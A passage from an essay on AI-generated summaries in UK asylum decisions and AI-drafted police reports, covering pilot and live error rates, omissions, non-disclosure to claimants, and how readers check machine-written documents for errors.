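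The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers given AI summaries in the pilots reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than others. This was a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Specialists had first read every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. A sample of decisions was of similar quality with and without the tool. Campaigners often repeat the finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but the survey had 26 respondents, so this was about six people.

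The finding on quality doesn't apply to the tool as the Home Office now uses it. In the pilot, specialists removed the worst summaries before any caseworker saw them. In live use, specialists check only a few, and the results are worse. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists examined 203 summaries between April and July 2026 and failed 22%. They gave 56 a second review and failed 30 of those, or 15% of the whole sample.

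Campaigners at Open Rights Group, who obtained these figures, estimate that the Home Office processed about 70,000 cases in those months. If the sample was typical, between 10,000 and 15,000 summaries were unfit for use. This range is rough because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote or how it chose the sample. It is also unclear whether the tool got worse after the pilot, since the specialists may have used a different standard.

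The live standard was lenient about omissions. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a marking form with five criteria, including whether the summary leaves out the most important facts. But a summary can fail only on usefulness or factual consistency. The measured failure rate may therefore miss some otherwise accurate summaries that omit, for example, a threat against the claimant's brother.

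The Home Office's answer is that a person decides. In the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), a written reply to a parliamentary question, the minister Alex Norris said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding. The department repeated in October that the tools can't be used in isolation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Illingworth objects that the tool can save 23 minutes of reading only by replacing some of it, though a caseworker who has already read a transcript could also use the summary to refresh their memory. Still, the time saved creates a temptation to read less, and even a caseworker who reads everything may not compare the summary with the transcript. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, say that caseworkers have no duty to do so. The designers also left references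 to the transcript out of the pilot summaries to keep the tool simple.

Claimants could spot an omission most easily because they know what they said. They may correct the interview record, but they can't see the summary. Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August 2026 that claimants "are not specifically told" about the use of AI, and Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found in October that this had not changed. The group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* reports that a legal opinion it commissioned concluded that not telling claimants is probably unlawful. No court has ruled on that. The borders inspector, who monitors the Home Office, has asked the group for information while choosing next year's inspections.

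### Looking for the wrong kind of error

It matters to a judge or an appeal reviewer whether a person or software wrote a document, mostly because they don't have time to check all of it against the evidence. They look for mistakes where they expect them, and software makes different mistakes from people.

Suppose a police report contains 40 statements, one of which is wrong, and a defence lawyer has time to check five of them against the recording. If she thinks the officer wrote the report, she has no reason to check one statement before another, so her chance of finding the error is 5 in 40, or 12.5%. If she knows that software wrote it from the audio alone, she can pick her five from the eight statements about who was speaking or what people were doing with their hands, which the software couldn't see. If the error is among those eight, her chance rises to 5 in 8, or 62.5%.

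EFF gives the example of a report that says someone "made a threatening gesture". A program that works only from audio can't see a gesture, so either the officer added the phrase or the program guessed. A lawyer who believes the officer wrote the whole report would ask about the officer's view of the scene and perhaps about a motive to exaggerate. It would not occur to her that the program might have guessed.

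To get the eight statements, she needs to know that the program had no video. A sentence saying that AI helped write the report would not tell her that.

People usually check a colleague's document by asking the colleague, but that also works less well here. As EFF points out, the officer's own memory is the only remaining evidence of who wrote what. An officer who read and signed a fluent account months ago may sincerely remember the event as the draft described it. A judge who reads the report and then hears the officer say the same thing could count one draft as two pieces of evidence, like the reviewer in the fraud example. Nahar's participants were also more lenient towards bad arguments when they believed a person had written them, so not knowing that a machine was involved may also make readers less careful in general.

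Omissions are even harder to trace to the summarising tool. A tribunal judge with the full interview transcript could discover that a refusal ignored the threat to the claimant's brother. The judge would restore the claim and blame a careless caseworker, so the team that runs the tool would never hear of the omission.

Some evidence suggests that marking AI-written text helps, but mostly with finding the documents. Palm Beach could list its AI-written reports, while Lafayette could not. Such a list makes an audit possible, but it doesn't show that any lawyer or judge has caught more errors because of the sentence at the bottom of a report.

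The asylum tool shows that a label may do little without other changes. Its users know that the summaries come from AI, and some have doubts. Illingworth reports that the inbox for faulty summaries received seven messages in four months, although specialists had failed 45 of 203 sampled summaries. Perhaps caseworkers corrected the errors without reporting them, or did not see them. The Home Office can't tell which, because it has no record of what they did with each summary.

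California's rule on first drafts could produce such a record for police reports. An auditor with both the first draft and the signed report could count how many drafts officers signed without changing a word. The auditor could then check a sample of those against the recordings to see how many the officers should have changed.
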